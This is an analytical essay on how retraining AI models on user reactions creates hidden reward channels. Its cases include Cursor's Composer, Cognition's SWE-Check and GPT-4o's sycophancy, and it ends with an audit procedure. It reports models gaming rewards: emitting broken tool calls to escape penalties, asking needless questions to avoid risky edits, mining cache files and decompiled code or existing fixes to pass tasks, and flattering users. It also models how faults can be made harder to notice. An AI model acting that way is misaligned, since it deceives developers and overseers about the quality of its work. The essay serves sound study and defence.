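The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models handled the same number of requests, developers accepted almost as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. The improvement came from withholding suggestions that developers would have rejected. For example, if developers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions and reject 70, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49.

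Cursor chose acceptance as the goal, so the reward is not hidden. But it depends on a keypress, which a developer may make before finding out whether the code works.

Policy gradient methods also need data from the current version of the model, because older suggestions no longer represent what it would do. Cursor had to release each new version to collect data for the next training step, and the release and data collection together took 1.5 to 2 hours. Each release was therefore part of training, unlike in the payment pipeline, where a model is released after training has finished.

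### From reaction to new model in five hours

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar cycle for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code at a developer's request. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Software in the editor records how developers respond to the current version, over billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes).
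2. Cursor converts these responses into rewards.
3. A training step adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. The new version runs through several evaluation suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineering work.
5. If the results show no significant regression, Cursor deploys the new version.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but a developer's computer is much easier to simulate than the developer's reactions. Training on live use avoids guessing what those reactions would be.

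Cursor tested the resulting improvements to Composer 1.5 on live users in an A/B test:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but the first two are small, and Cursor did not report the sample size, the margin of error, or whether those two figures are relative changes or percentage points. Response time may also have affected developers' reactions. Intercom's experiment with delayed replies showed that timing alone can change how people react, although slower replies did better in that experiment.

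Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* explains how Cursor measures such reactions when it tests changes to its harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. The "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's code changes that remain in the codebase after fixed intervals. A language model also reads developers' replies to judge whether they were satisfied. If a developer pastes in an error report, the agent probably failed, and if the developer moves on to the next feature, it probably succeeded. Inferring success from moving on resembles Intercom's assumed resolutions, although a developer who keeps building on the code gives better evidence than a customer who leaves. Cursor has not published Composer's full reward, which may not match these measures exactly.

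This training meets all three conditions for a reward channel. Cursor chose developers' reactions as a signal, as chatbot companies did with user ratings, so the channel is only partly hidden. Cursor has reported two kinds of behaviour that it mistakenly rewarded through this signal.

### How discarded examples rewarded broken tool calls

Composer uses tools, for example to read a file, by writing a structured command called a tool call. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues describe these calls as deliberate, but a simple model shows that they could become more common without any planning.

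Suppose the model has two options on a task. It attempts the task with probability π and produces a broken call with probability 1 − π. An attempt succeeds with probability p, success earns +1, and failure earns −1. Training adjusts a single number, θ, that sets the preference for attempting:

π = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶿ)

A simple policy gradient changes θ in proportion to the reward multiplied by the slope of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. That slope is 1 − π for an attempt and −π for a broken call. The possible outcomes are:

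| Outcome | Probability | Reward | Push on θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeds | πp | +1 | 1 − π |
| Attempt fails | π(1 − p) | −1 | −(1 − π) |
| Broken call, discarded | 1 − π | None | 0 |
| Broken call, scored as a failure | 1 − π | −1 | π |

If Cursor discards the broken calls, the expected push comes only from the attempts:

π(1 − π)p − π(1 − π)(1 − p) = π(1 − π)(2p − 1)

The expected push is negative whenever p is below one half. Attempts then become less likely, and because the two probabilities add up to 1, broken calls become more likely, even though the model never receives a reward for one. With π = 0.9 and p = 0.3, the expected push is 0.09 × (−0.4) = −0.036.

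Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. In the simple model, giving them −1 adds (1 − π) × π to the expected push:

π(1 − π)(2p − 1) + π(1 − π) = 2pπ(1 − π)

This is never negative. In the same example it is +0.054, so the model learns to attempt the task even though it will usually fail. Composer's real situation is more complicated because a task can involve hundreds of tool calls and developers' reactions are noisy.

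The threshold of one half also depends on how the training system processes rewards. Many systems subtract an average reward, b, from every reward to reduce noise. This is normally harmless because its effects on the actions cancel out. If the system discards one of the actions, the effects no longer cancel, and the expected push becomes π(1 − π)(2p − 1 − b). With an average reward of 0.4, the model would move towards broken calls on any task where its chance of success was below 70%. Scoring broken calls as failures makes b cancel again and restores the push of 2pπ(1 − π).

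Discarding these examples can also make the training data look better as the model gets worse. Suppose developers set 50 easy tasks, on which the model's attempts succeed 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, on which they succeed 30% of the time. If the model attempts every task, it completes 60. If it later produces broken calls on 40 of the hard tasks, it completes only 48, but those 40 examples are discarded, so the success rate in the training data rises from 60% to 80%.

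The later such a fault is detected, the harder it is to reverse. Both formulas contain π(1 − π), so learning slows when the model rarely attempts a task. After the fix, the push towards attempting is about 25 times weaker at π = 0.01 than at π = 0.5, because so few examples contain an attempt.

A data filter can therefore work as a reward without giving any example a score. Orseau and Armstrong warned of a similar bias from deleting interrupted episodes. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also discusses excluding attempts that exceed the maximum length. It cites one group that found this made outputs grow longer too quickly, as the simple model predicts if overlong attempts would otherwise have counted as failures. Other groups had mixed results. Cursor saw no benefit from the exclusion in small tests and kept overlong attempts in its training data.

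Cursor now also monitors tool errors in live use and sends an alert if errors of a known kind rise well above the usual level for that tool and model. This should catch a sudden increase, but it could miss a gradual one if Cursor recalculates the usual level from recent data. Heule and Katz do not say how often it does so.

### Questions instead of edits

Cursor based part of Composer's reward on the edits it made. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. This was harder to recognise as a fault than a broken tool call, because a question is often the right response to an ambiguous request. (In *CharacterFlywheel*, the bias ran the other way, because users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question.)

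The arrangement resembles Tab's reward, which is 0 for showing nothing and negative for a bad suggestion. Tab's designers chose the threshold they wanted for showing suggestions, and the developer loses little when Tab shows nothing. But a question from Composer interrupts the developer and leaves the work undone, so the reward has to score an unnecessary question lower than a reasonable attempt.

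Jackson and colleagues report that the edit rate would have kept falling steeply, because a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive never reversed. With a fixed threshold, the rate would settle once the model stopped making the riskiest edits. The researchers do not explain the quirk, but subtracting an average reward could have this effect. Suppose the chance that an edit succeeds is spread evenly between 0 and 100%, questions contribute nothing to training, and the system compares each edit with the average edit. At first the average chance is 50%, so the model learns to replace edits below 50% with questions. The average among the remaining edits is then 75%, so the model learns to replace edits below 75% too, and so on. The share of tasks that end in an edit falls from 100% to 50%, 25% and then 12.5%.

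Cursor noticed the problem because it was monitoring the edit rate, and then changed the reward to stabilise that rate. Its post charts the edit rate over time but does not describe the new reward. The edit rate would also fall if developers asked more vague questions. To tell whether a fall is bad, someone has to compare the rate with other measures or read some of the conversations.

A release check can miss this kind of change if it compares each version only with the one before. Suppose every release lowers the edit rate by 1%, which would probably not count as a significant regression. At one release every five hours, about 33 releases in a week would lower the edit rate by 28%. The Composer 2 report describes an "eager editing" evaluation, which checks that the model does not edit code when it should only answer a question. A model that edits less might well score better on it. Another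 of the report's evaluations covers ambiguous requests, and it could catch excessive questions if its scoring penalises them.

### Are developers harder to fool than benchmarks?

Cursor acknowledges that training on live use increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit every step between a developer's reaction and the reward. But it argues that such hacks are harder to get away with, because cheating on a benchmark earns a model a higher score, while real users trying to get work done "are less forgiving". Jackson and colleagues therefore treat each attempted hack as a bug report that helps them improve the training.

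Models can easily cheat on benchmarks. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* examined how Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max solved problems on SWE-bench Pro, a test of coding agents. In 63% of its successful solutions, the model had found the existing fix instead of working one out. Its score dropped sharply when Cursor blocked it from seeing the project's history and restricted its internet access. A developer's new bug usually has no published fix to copy, so this shortcut would earn much less reward in live use.

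However, developers' intolerance did not prevent either of Composer's failures. The filter discarded the broken tool calls before any complaint about them could affect training, and engineers discovered the excess questions by monitoring the edit rate. Cursor's argument depends on the reward matching what users want, which it did not do in either case.

Even a perfectly recorded reaction can reflect only what the developer has noticed. Suppose an edit that seems fine earns +1 and an edit with a noticed fault earns −1. If f is the share of edits with a fault and d is the share of those faults that the developer notices in time, then:

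expected reward = 1 − 2fd

Training can raise this reward by reducing faults or by making them harder to notice. A model earns 0.64 if 20% of its edits have faults and developers notice 90% of those faults, but it earns 0.70 if 25% have faults and developers notice only 60% of them. The model could make faults harder to notice by writing code that hides error messages, so that a program continues with wrong data instead of crashing.

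Cursor's argument is therefore convincing for faults that appear quickly, such as code that doesn't run or a button in the wrong place. It is much weaker for security holes, missing tests and code that will be hard to change later. Developers also differ in which faults they notice. An experienced engineer who reads every line may reject an edit that a beginner would keep because the program seems to work.

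The problem is worse when a flaw takes months to surface. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If someone finds a security hole after three months, Cursor could already have released more than 400 newer versions. Cursor could wait longer before calculating the reward, but the data would then come from a model it had long since replaced. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on such old data is harder and makes over-optimisation more likely. The need for fresh data therefore favours quick reactions, whether or not they are the most informative.

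Cursor expects this to change as agents take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours. The feedback would be rarer but clearer, because the developer would judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should help with faults that appear only when the parts of a program run together, but it may not help with hidden faults, since a developer who receives several hours of work has more code to check and may read less of it.

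Independent tests offer some protection, because a security test can find a hole that no developer has noticed. CursorBench and the other evaluations may catch faults that developers' reactions don't reveal. Cursor has not reported a case in which live training made faults less visible, but such a case would be hard to detect from developers' reactions.

### A reward that people revise between runs

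Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, used people's reactions less directly. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that looks for bugs in a developer's latest changes. Cognition built it for the code editor Windsurf with Applied Compute, a company that trains specialised models. They trained it by reinforcement learning on changes with known bugs. According to Applied Compute, the code came from public repositories, not from Windsurf's customers.

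The reactions came from staff who used early versions. When they complained that the model flagged too many harmless changes, the team changed the measure it was trying to raise:

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

Here P is precision, the share of reported bugs that are real, and R is recall, the share of real bugs that the model reports. The team reduced β from 1 to 0.5. At any given P and R, this quadruples the weight of a small gain in precision relative to an equal gain in recall.

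To measure how long staff were willing to wait, the team recorded how soon they switched away after starting a check, and used this to penalise slow responses. If half of them had left after 20 seconds, a check estimated to take 20 seconds would receive about half of the maximum penalty. Combining this penalty with the main reward from the start tended to produce a very fast model that missed real bugs. The team got better results by training for accuracy first and adding the penalty in a shorter second phase.

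Feng and colleagues write that feedback from production drives each training run, but people interpret that feedback and change the reward between runs. During a run, the reward is a fixed formula. The model can still exploit the formula, as the fast version did, but it cannot gain by influencing the testers or keeping their complaints out of the data. With this arrangement, however, the team cannot correct a mistake until the next run, and it learns only from a small group of colleagues who may not resemble its customers.

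Human testers notice a false alarm immediately but may never learn about a bug that the model missed, so their complaints push the team towards a model that reports less. Testing on known bugs can show how many the model misses. SWE-check matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on held-out problems of the kind used in training, but its F measure remained 0.29 behind Opus's on bugs from Cognition's own code, which the team had kept out of training. The second result is probably a better guide to how many bugs it would miss in unfamiliar code.

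### What Cursor has published since

Cursor's later accounts focus on simulated training, where it has found more unintended behaviours. The Composer 2 report describes penalties for particular kinds of poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Engineers also watched for new habits during training and sometimes added rewards to correct them. For example, Composer 2 had started to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments, and at times the terminal was the only tool it used.

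In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* described a more precise way to correct a bad tool call. One error among hundreds of calls hardly affects the reward for the whole task, so the model gets little information about which call was wrong. Cursor now inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, where the error occurred. The hint changes the model's probabilities for its next action, and Cursor trains the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint. This corrects the individual call without relying on a developer's reaction or the result of the whole task.

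Composer 2.5 also found new ways to cheat on artificial tasks. For some of these tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a working program and asked the model to rebuild it. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs) from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Cursor found these cases with AI agents that monitored the training.

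The Composer 2.5 announcement reports no new results from live training. Cursor's announcement of its sale to SpaceX presents Grok 4.6 as an early example of what the two companies can build together, but does not say whether they will train their joint models on developers' reactions.

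## What the cases share and which rules create a reward channel

In Cursor's data filter, New York University's vaccine reminders and OpenAI's A/B tests, which have little software in common, outputs that drew a good reaction or escaped a bad one became more likely to appear again. This is the third condition for a reward channel. It separates the cases more than the other conditions do, because a feedback loop can also make such outputs less likely.

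Retraining can weaken or strengthen a hospital model's predictions. On the sepsis ward, clinicians who act on a correct warning make it look like a false alarm, so the next model warns less. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a loop that strengthens a prediction. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant. The hospital does not offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone below 10%. The patient dies without it, as do others like them, and the model retrained on the next five years of records predicts a 0% chance.

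Here the clinicians' acceptance of a low estimate makes low estimates more likely. If they had rejected it and treated such patients, some might have lived, which would have raised the next estimate. All three conditions therefore hold in this hypothetical example.

### Twelve cases compared

In the table, the cycle is the time from one version or training step to the next.

| Case | Reaction | Route back | All three conditions? | Cycle | Who noticed a problem | Evidence |
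|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud verdicts | Investigator confirms or clears a payment | Label | Only if the score sways the verdict | About a day | Nobody has measured it | Tests on recorded payments |
| Blocked bank applications | None, the block is automatic | Label | No | A month | Researchers | Simulation |
| Treatment that works | Clinician acts on a warning | Label | No, success counts against the warning | Not specified | Researchers | Simulation |
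| ECMO withheld | Clinician accepts a poor prognosis | Label | Yes | Five years | Researchers | Hypothetical example |
| Vaccine reminders | Clinician responds or ignores | Label | Yes | A day | The designers, in part | Production pilot |
| Fin | Customer leaves or asks for more help | Release decision, possibly reward | Yes | Not published | Customers and Intercom's staff | Production reports |
| GPT-4o | User rates an answer | Reward and release decision | Yes | Two to three months | Some testers, then the public | Production reports |
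| Simulated chatbot users | User rates an answer | Reward | Yes | One training round | Researchers | Simulation |
| Goblins | None needed | Designed style reward | No | Months | Users and OpenAI's staff | Production report |
| Cursor Tab | Developer accepts or rejects | Reward | Yes, but Cursor chose the goal | 1.5 to 2 hours | No problem reported | Production report |
| Composer | Developer responds to the agent's work | Reward and filter | Yes | About five hours | Cursor's engineers | Production report |
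| Krueger's two tests | None, the surroundings react | Outer loop | No, there is no operator | One step or more | Researchers, by design | Toy experiment |

Seven of the 12 cases meet all three conditions, and five of those seven come from real products or hospitals. In all five, the organisation had decided to use the reaction but had not chosen some of the behaviour that this could reward. No published production case shows a completely hidden channel, like that of the hurried investigators, in which a reaction becomes a reward without anyone deciding to use it. Such channels may be rare, or they may go unreported because companies have not noticed them.

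In the production cases, people usually found the problem through a signal that training did not use. Cursor was tracking the edit rate, and OpenAI counted mentions of goblins. With GPT-4o, the signal was public complaints, which were also reactions to the model but were separate from the ratings used to train it.

### How directly each rule rewards a reaction

The rules differ in how much information they pass from people to the model. A choice between two versions gives one yes-or-no answer per release, however many people took part in the test, while a reward can use a separate reaction to every output.

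The most direct rule is therefore to use people's reactions as rewards. This is harmless if people can judge what the company cares about when they react and the model cannot avoid being scored. A developer can see at once that Tab has completed the wrong word, but may keep a Composer edit without noticing its security hole. Composer could also avoid a score by asking unnecessary questions.

A filter that drops bad outcomes comes next, because it changes which rewards count. Users can also create this filter by leaving. Pagan and colleagues describe speech-recognition products that understand non-native speakers poorly. If those speakers stop using the product, the company's new recordings come mostly from people it already served well, and the next model may serve the others even worse. The failures disappear from the data, as with Composer's broken tool calls. A filter is harmless if what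 it removes is unrelated to the model's performance, as when a team deletes a day of logs after a server fault.

Labels taken from dismissals or silence create a reward channel less directly, because a model trained on them learns to predict reactions and another rule then has to act on the prediction. These labels can mislead because one reaction can mean several things, as with the overridden alerts at Vanderbilt. Ancker and colleagues note that some overrides have been linked to serious harm, including deaths. Such labels are harmless if the reaction means the same thing regardless of what the model has shown, or if a later outcome replaces the label when the two disagree.

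Release decisions based on approval pass on less information, but they can create a reward channel even when a company trains no models. OpenAI reports that Intercom compared models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 for Fin, its customer service agent, using live tests of resolution rates and customer satisfaction, and moved to GPT-4.1 within days. OpenAI had already trained both models, so customers' reactions could affect only which one Fin used.

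Approval is a harmless criterion if a measure that approval cannot raise can block the release. Intercom may be moving in this direction. For Apex 1.0, it publicised the total resolution rate, which VentureBeat gives as 73.1%, against 71.1% for GPT-5.4. Intercom's *Fin's CX Model Suite* reports that Apex 2.0 has 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations (invented statements) than its predecessor. A customer who silently gives up improves neither of the Apex 2.0 figures. But these are advertised results, and Intercom does not say which measures can block a release.

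A retraining trigger only sets when a model is retrained. It is harmless if it depends on a date or on data that operators' reactions do not affect. Otherwise, it can leave a version in service because nobody has objected to it. In medicine, even a trigger based on patients' outcomes can mislead. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model's predicted risks match the observed ones both before and after deployment, the model is useless for treatment decisions because it has not changed any outcomes. If the trigger never goes off, the model may therefore not be helping anyone.

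The cases are ordered by how direct they are, not by how much harm they did. OpenAI's choice of a GPT-4o version, for example, was a single decision, but it put a flattering model into general use.

### Why some channels are stronger than others

Cycle speed can matter more than the number of versions a company compares at once. In the earlier release check, quality and likeability contribute equally to each candidate's score. Choosing the better of two candidates raises likeability by about 0.40 standard deviations on average, and choosing the best of 1,000 raises it by about 2.3. But ten releases in a row, each the better of two, would add about 4.0 if each pair starts from the previous winner and varies as much as before. Composer's five-hour cycle allows ten releases in about two days, while GPT-4o had five major updates in a year. A fast cycle also lets a company correct a mistake sooner,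 which OpenAI could not do with the goblins in GPT-5.5.

Models also differ in how much they can influence the people who react to their outputs. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* uses a distinction from Yuval Noah Harari's book *Sapiens* between forecasts that don't affect what they predict, such as a forecast of rain, and forecasts that can, such as a forecast of higher oil prices that makes people buy oil and so pushes the price up. The New York model could favour clinicians who tend to respond, but it could not persuade anyone, because it could only decide who saw a fixed reminder. A fraud score may sway an investigator, though it is only one number. A chatbot writes the entire answer that its user rates, and with memory it can adapt the answer to that user.

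Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, which could be more useful because coding habits differ between companies. But the reward would depend on a smaller group of developers, and the model could learn which faults that group tends to miss.

A later outcome can correct a misleading reaction if it arrives in time and does not depend on the reaction. If cardholders take a month to dispute fraudulent payments, a pipeline that retrains daily will have produced about 30 model versions by then. In the ECMO example, the death is known for certain but doesn't help, because withholding the treatment may have caused it. Flattery often has no later outcome that a company can observe.

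None of these cases requires a model to understand its operators or intend to influence them. In the prisoner's dilemma test by Krueger and colleagues, the agent's policy was a single number, which a formula turned into a probability of defecting. Such an agent cannot represent a person or plan to manipulate one, yet the outer loop still favoured agents that had changed their surroundings. A large language model might also work out what its users like, but the channel would exist even if it did not.

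### Biased data and badly specified rewards

Several of these cases are ordinary examples of biased data or badly specified rewards, and a sceptic could fairly object that a new term adds nothing to them. The insurer that never investigates type B claims has biased data, as does the simulated bank that counts its own blocks as frauds. Krueger and colleagues mention a medical model that predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma, because doctors had treated such patients more aggressively. That treatment came before the model, so it was not a reaction to the model's output.

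The goblins came from a badly specified reward. Jackson and colleagues give another example, in which a model splits code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score. This kind of failure does not require anyone to react.

GPT-4o is a mixed case. Its badly specified reward, which overvalued user approval, is enough to explain why the model flattered people. The idea of a reward channel helps explain why the live test did not stop it, since the test also measured approval. Collecting more reactions can help when a team's data leaves some people out, but if the reactions themselves favour the wrong outputs, it makes the team more confident in the wrong answer.

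Checking whether the reward is well specified would also miss some cases. Krueger and colleagues conclude from their tests that a performance measure specifies only the goal, while the choice of learning algorithm helps determine how the learner reaches it. In Composer's case, the penalty for failure may have been sensible, but the fault lay in which failures Cursor left out.

The classification by Pagan and colleagues presents a harder challenge to the term. It sorts feedback loops into five types according to what a decision affects:

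- who enters the data
- people's actual characteristics
- the measured version of those characteristics
- the outcome
- the model, through its training or validation data

The sepsis ward and the ECMO rule both involve the outcome type, but the sepsis loop weakens the original prediction while the ECMO loop strengthens it. Medical researchers already call these negative and positive feedback. A hidden reward channel is a kind of positive feedback that runs through somebody's reaction. The term is useful as a warning to teams that a test based on the same people's reactions may share the fault it is supposed to find.

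### Using a reaction and leaving it unchecked

Another objection is that companies have to learn from reactions, or their models will go stale. It's true that models go stale. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, researchers trained a model on data from 2016 and 2017 to predict which emergency patients a hospital would admit, then simulated its use from 2018 to 2023. Compared with no retraining, retraining every six months raised the model's average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893 and its accuracy from 83.0% to 85.9%.

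That is a good argument for retraining, but not for retraining on reactions to the model. The simulated model was trained on actual admissions, which its predictions could not influence. Retraining every three months did no better than retraining every six, with an AUROC of 0.892. The hospital could therefore have waited months for reliable outcomes with little loss of performance.

The objection is stronger for chatbots and customer service, where a reaction is often the best evidence available. Nobody can tell whether a reply was pleasant without some sign from the person who received it. VentureBeat reports that Fin's resolution rate rose from 23% at launch to an average of 67% by March 2026, and customers giving up probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* credits the new model partly to evaluations that use billions of data points from past customer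 service, and describes this as a flywheel for training further models. A company that ignored its customers' reactions would probably fall behind its competitors.

But a company can use reactions and still check them. It uses reactions when they affect training or the choice of version, and it leaves them unchecked when nothing independent of them can overrule them. Cognition used its testers' complaints to revise a reward between training runs, and also tested the model on known bugs. In April 2025, OpenAI let users' approval outweigh its expert testers' doubts. OpenAI later wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

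In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people grow tired of. But it still relies on users' reactions without checking them, so it would not help a user who has come to believe something false and is still grateful for the conversation.

What people do next can be better evidence than how satisfied they are. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a customer asked Intercom to measure how often people get in touch again after Fin supposedly solved their problem. Intercom has marked the request as released. The measure should expose some false resolutions, but a person who gives up and never returns will still be counted as a success.

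## How to audit a retraining pipeline for hidden reward channels

A team can look for reward channels by following every logged reaction through the pipeline to the next release, then checking the released model against evidence unaffected by those reactions. Nobody appears to have tested a complete audit of this kind. The procedure below combines practices from the cases with methods that researchers have tried separately.

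This section uses one invented example, a support agent that handles 100,000 conversations a week. Every Monday, the company trains a new version on the previous week's conversations. The new version handles a tenth of the traffic for two days, and the company releases it if it resolves a larger share of conversations than the old one. As at Intercom, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help.

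### Tracing each reaction

The team starts by listing every reaction it logs, whether or not anyone means to use it in training. Support staff should help with the list, because they know which boxes they tick only to close a ticket. Engineers then search the pipeline for every reward, label, filter, release decision or trigger that uses each reaction. They might find the following:

| Reaction | What the pipeline does with it | All three conditions? |
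|---|---|---|
| Customer gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Turns it into a reward | Yes |
| Customer leaves without asking for more | Counts it towards the release decision | Yes |
| Customer asks for a person | Drops the conversation from the training data | Yes, because a bad answer escapes its penalty |
| Staff tag the topic of a handed-over conversation | Uses the tag as a label | Only if staff see the agent's own guess first |
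| Fifty customers complain in one day | Starts an extra retraining run | Yes, because versions that draw few complaints stay longer |
| Customer gets in touch again within seven days | Shows it on a dashboard | No, nothing acts on it |

The third row is easy to miss because nobody gives those conversations a score, as with Composer's discarded tool calls.

The team can check the second condition by reading the code, which shows where a reaction goes, but it has to measure the other two. The company could hide the agent's guess from a random half of the staff to see whether the guess influences the topic tag. If staff choose the same tag as the agent 90% of the time when they see its guess and 75% when they don't, about 100 tags in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The team can find out what a reward favours by comparing its scores for different answers to the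 same question, as OpenAI did in its goblin audit.

The team has to repeat the tracing whenever a rule changes. For example, if an engineer later added repeat contacts to the reward, they would become part of a channel. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends linking every redeployment to a documented reason, an updated evaluation record and an explicit approval. Such a trail would help a team find out when a reaction began to affect releases, but it would not show that the evaluation relied on the same customers' approval as the training.

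User reactions can be worth keeping in the training data even when an audit finds that they act as a hidden reward. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares answers a model revised using a user's specific feedback with answers it revised from the conversation alone, and argues that the feedback contains information language models miss. For example, a support agent trained without user ratings might never learn that its instructions confuse people.

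### Counting what training leaves out

The team should record how many conversations each filter removes and why. People should then review a random sample of both the removed and the kept conversations, using the same standard for both groups.

Suppose the support agent's pipeline keeps 80,000 conversations a week and drops 20,000 because the customer asked for a person. Reviewers check 100 of each and find a wrong answer in 60 of the dropped conversations and 10 of the kept ones. The 95% intervals are about 50–69% and 6–17%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. At these rates, the filter removes roughly 12,000 wrong answers a week and leaves about 8,000, so the next version learns from only about 40% of the agent's mistakes.

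The company could count the dropped mistakes as failures, which is how Cursor fixed Composer's broken tool calls. It should not count every handover as a failure, because the agent would then learn to avoid handing over customers who need a person.

### Escalations and repeat contacts

If escalations fall because the agent solves more problems, repeat contacts should not rise. Suppose escalations fall from 20,000 to 17,000 a week while repeat contacts rise from 8,000 to 9,500. The agent may be turning away people who then come back. An outage or a price rise could also bring people back, so the team should compare the old and new versions of the agent over the same days instead of one week with the next.

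This comparison works only if the company assigns whole customers to a version, not single conversations. The company should also attribute a repeat contact to the version that handled the first conversation, whichever version or channel receives the second. The new version handles about 2,900 conversations over two days, enough for a rise in repeat contacts from 8% to 9.5% to be statistically significant about three times in four.

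The weekly schedule is a bigger problem, because a seven-day count for a two-day trial isn't complete until nine days after the trial began, and by then the company has already started testing the next version. The company could retrain every two weeks, or it could keep a few per cent of customers on an older version for a month. The second option preserves the weekly schedule and exposes slow changes, but those customers miss a month of improvements.

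Other pairs can expose other faults. One such pair is the number of refund problems customers report as solved and the number of refunds in the payment system.

### Measures that can stop a release

At least one measure that can stop a release should never enter the reward or the training data. For the support agent, this could be the share of promised refunds that appear in payment records, or the agent's accuracy on questions with known answers.

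Another option is to replay real conversations. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* takes recent conversations, removes the old model's final response and has the candidate model write a new one. OpenAI then looks for new faults in the responses and estimates how common known ones will be. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* reports that, for undesired behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in GPT-5.4, this method correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for a baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts.

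A small company that may not have enough conversations of its own might use public ones. OpenAI also tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, but noted that people who volunteer their chats may not be typical and that AI use has changed. Agents that use tools are the hardest case, because their behaviour depends on what the tools return. For our support agent, another model would have to simulate the refund system.

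Replay has a more basic limit for this audit because recorded customers cannot react to the new response. Replay can show that a version stalls more often, but not that stalling makes people leave.

The team should also check that its release measure responds to quality. *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 Google checklist by Breck, Cai and colleagues, suggests small live trials of a deliberately degraded model to see how test scores relate to results with users. The company could give 1% of customers a version that can't access a fifth of the help articles. If the resolution rate doesn't fall, it is a poor guide to quality. In a similar trial, Intercom delayed its replies and the resolution rate rose. These trials make service worse for some customers, so the company should exclude urgent problems.

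Training a model on a monitor's flags can teach it to avoid being flagged without stopping the behaviour, which is a reason to keep some monitors' flags out of training.

Even a measure that isn't used in training becomes less useful if the team keeps retrying against it. Suppose a bad candidate model has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the team tries five times, making small changes between attempts, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The team can limit attempts or use new test cases for each one.

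### What a 1% slice can detect

The company should set aside a random slice of conversations for people to check independently. It should choose them before the agent answers, so that nothing the agent does can affect the choice. Reviewers should not see the customer's rating or the version number, and they should check payment records or call some customers, because a transcript may not show whether the problem went away. (Random fraud investigations serve the same purpose.)

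A slice of 1% gives 1,000 conversations a week. Suppose reviewers find that the agent handled 10 of them badly. With p as the share found, n as the number checked and z = 1.96, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the 95% range:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is (0.0119 ± 0.0065) / 1.004, or roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, so the agent handles about 500 to 1,800 conversations badly each week.

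That is precise enough that comparing two weekly slices would almost certainly reveal a jump in the true rate from 1% to 5%. But a rise from 1% to 2% would be statistically significant less than half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that smaller rise, the team would need about 2,300 conversations from before the change and as many from after, which means pooling more than two weeks on each side.

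The slice is nearly useless for detecting rare harms. If the agent does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, this happens about 10 times a week, but the slice has only about a 10% chance of including even one case. Finding none in 1,000 conversations shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, which could still mean almost 300 cases a week.

An overall failure rate can also hide harm to a small group. In a slice of about 1,000 conversations, 2% of customers would account for about 20. If the agent handled half of those badly and everyone else's well, reviewers would find 10 bad conversations and report the same 1% failure rate as if the failures were spread across all customers. Williams and colleagues found this pattern with simulated users, so reviewers should look at who the affected customers are as well as how many there are.

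Reviewers' mistakes matter when bad conversations are this rare. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of good conversations as bad, they will report about 10 bad ones even in a week that had none. A second reviewer should therefore check every conversation that the first marks as bad.

The company can also train on some of these independent labels, as long as it keeps the rest for testing. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to do this. Hardt assumes that part of what the model predicts, such as the intrinsic quality of an item, does not depend on the model. He calls this part the stable signal and proves that repeated retraining with suitable regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) converges to its direction, even when the model's own influence on the data is far stronger.

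The result is encouraging, but a stable signal can still be a bad one. If customers consistently like flattery, that preference doesn't depend on the model either, and retraining could converge towards it. The proof also covers retraining, not a release rule that picks whichever version customers approve of most. Independent labels help because they add the right answer to the stable part of the data.

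### A rehearsal in which stalling pays

The most demanding check is to run the whole update rule in a staging environment, a test copy of the system with simulated customers, where influencing the reaction scores better than doing the job. If the rule does not produce that behaviour there, the team has some evidence that it won't in live use.

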